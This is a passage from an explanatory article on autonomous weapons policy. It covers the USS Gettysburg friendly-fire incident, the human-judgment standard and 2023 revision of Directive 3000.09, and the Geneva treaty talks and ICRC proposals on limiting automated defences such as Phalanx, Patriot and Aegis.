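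The 1991 manual has its own weakness. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to follow the rule that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A person would still make the decision, but the rule treated the lack of a correct reply as proof that the contact was hostile. The same rule endangered the returning fighter in the invented doctrine statement.

In December 2024, a month after CSET published its review, the crew of USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets after a run of failures in equipment and communication. The incident weakens the idea that the Navy's preference for human decisions protects friendly aircraft. The ship had the kind of equipment fault that the manual had warned about more than 30 years earlier, but the watch on duty did not know about it. They took the lack of friendly replies on their screens as evidence that there were no friendly jets. This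 resembles an error of omission as CSET defines it, and it suggests that the Navy can trust its machines too much even though it distrusts automatic firing.

The case strengthens the argument that organisation and training matter. Gettysburg had barely worked with its strike group before the shootdown, while other crews used the same combat system through more than a year of attacks with no known similar shootdown. The Navy's tradition evidently did not help a crew that lacked the practice and information to apply it.

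### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not settle this argument. It has set a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 but does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, these include the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

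Under this standard, the judgement can come before the attack. A captain who checks a doctrine statement, confirms that no friendly aircraft are due and then switches on automatic fire has arguably exercised human judgement over every shot that follows. Work defends this flexibility against those who believe people must be able to step in at every stage of an engagement. He is probably right that such a rule would be unworkable for a gun with two seconds to fire. But the standard gives a reviewer little basis for saying that a crew had too little training or information to judge anything.

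Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases are exempt if they target only equipment. The exemption is sensible for a weapon like Phalanx, but it has two gaps. An aircraft counts as equipment even with people aboard, so the limit on targets does little to protect pilots. The exemption also depends on the kind of attack a system is meant to stop, regardless of how long its automatic mode stays on. In 2003, Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles during long periods when none were coming.

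The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgement but changed the 2012 text's "human operator" to "operator" and "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". This looks more like tidying than a change of policy, because the operator is still a person. The revision also made a more substantial change by extending the exemption to supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.

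The threshold described earlier makes that extension harder to justify. When a ship has a crew, a missile hit is so harmful that a commander may accept firing on weak evidence. If the vessel is an uncrewed boat and losing a friendly jet would be nine times as bad as losing the boat, the system should fire only when the probability that the target is a real threat is at least 90 per cent. The directive leaves that choice to whoever sets the criteria.

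Another revision may be under way. A White House memorandum ordered one in mid-2026 and called on the government to "responsibly accelerate" its use of AI in intelligence and warfare. The 90 days allowed for the review ended by late October, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. Just Security has urged the Pentagon to clarify its definitions, including how narrowly an operator must specify a group of targets for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. This could matter for missile defence, because an operator who approves "everything in this raid" makes a much broader decision than one who approves a single track.

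### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, but they have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A draft text from May 2025, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

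A conference of the treaty's 128 members ended on 20 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a majority. Experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether to make them binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

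In automatic mode, Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis fit most proposed definitions of an autonomous weapon. This complicates negotiations over such weapons, because few governments want to ban one that protects a ship's crew from missiles. Many therefore favour a two-part approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area and duration of use, and require supervision by someone able to step in. Missile defences would usually fall into this second group. At the November conference, the ICRC again urged governments to act (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

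The ICRC's proposed limits would address some of the problems that a supervisor alone has not solved. A time limit would discourage crews from leaving automatic mode on between attacks. The ICRC also suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Crews could easily meet that condition in the open ocean, but it would be very hard to meet for a battery beside an international airport or a ship beneath an airway unless the authorities first closed the airspace.
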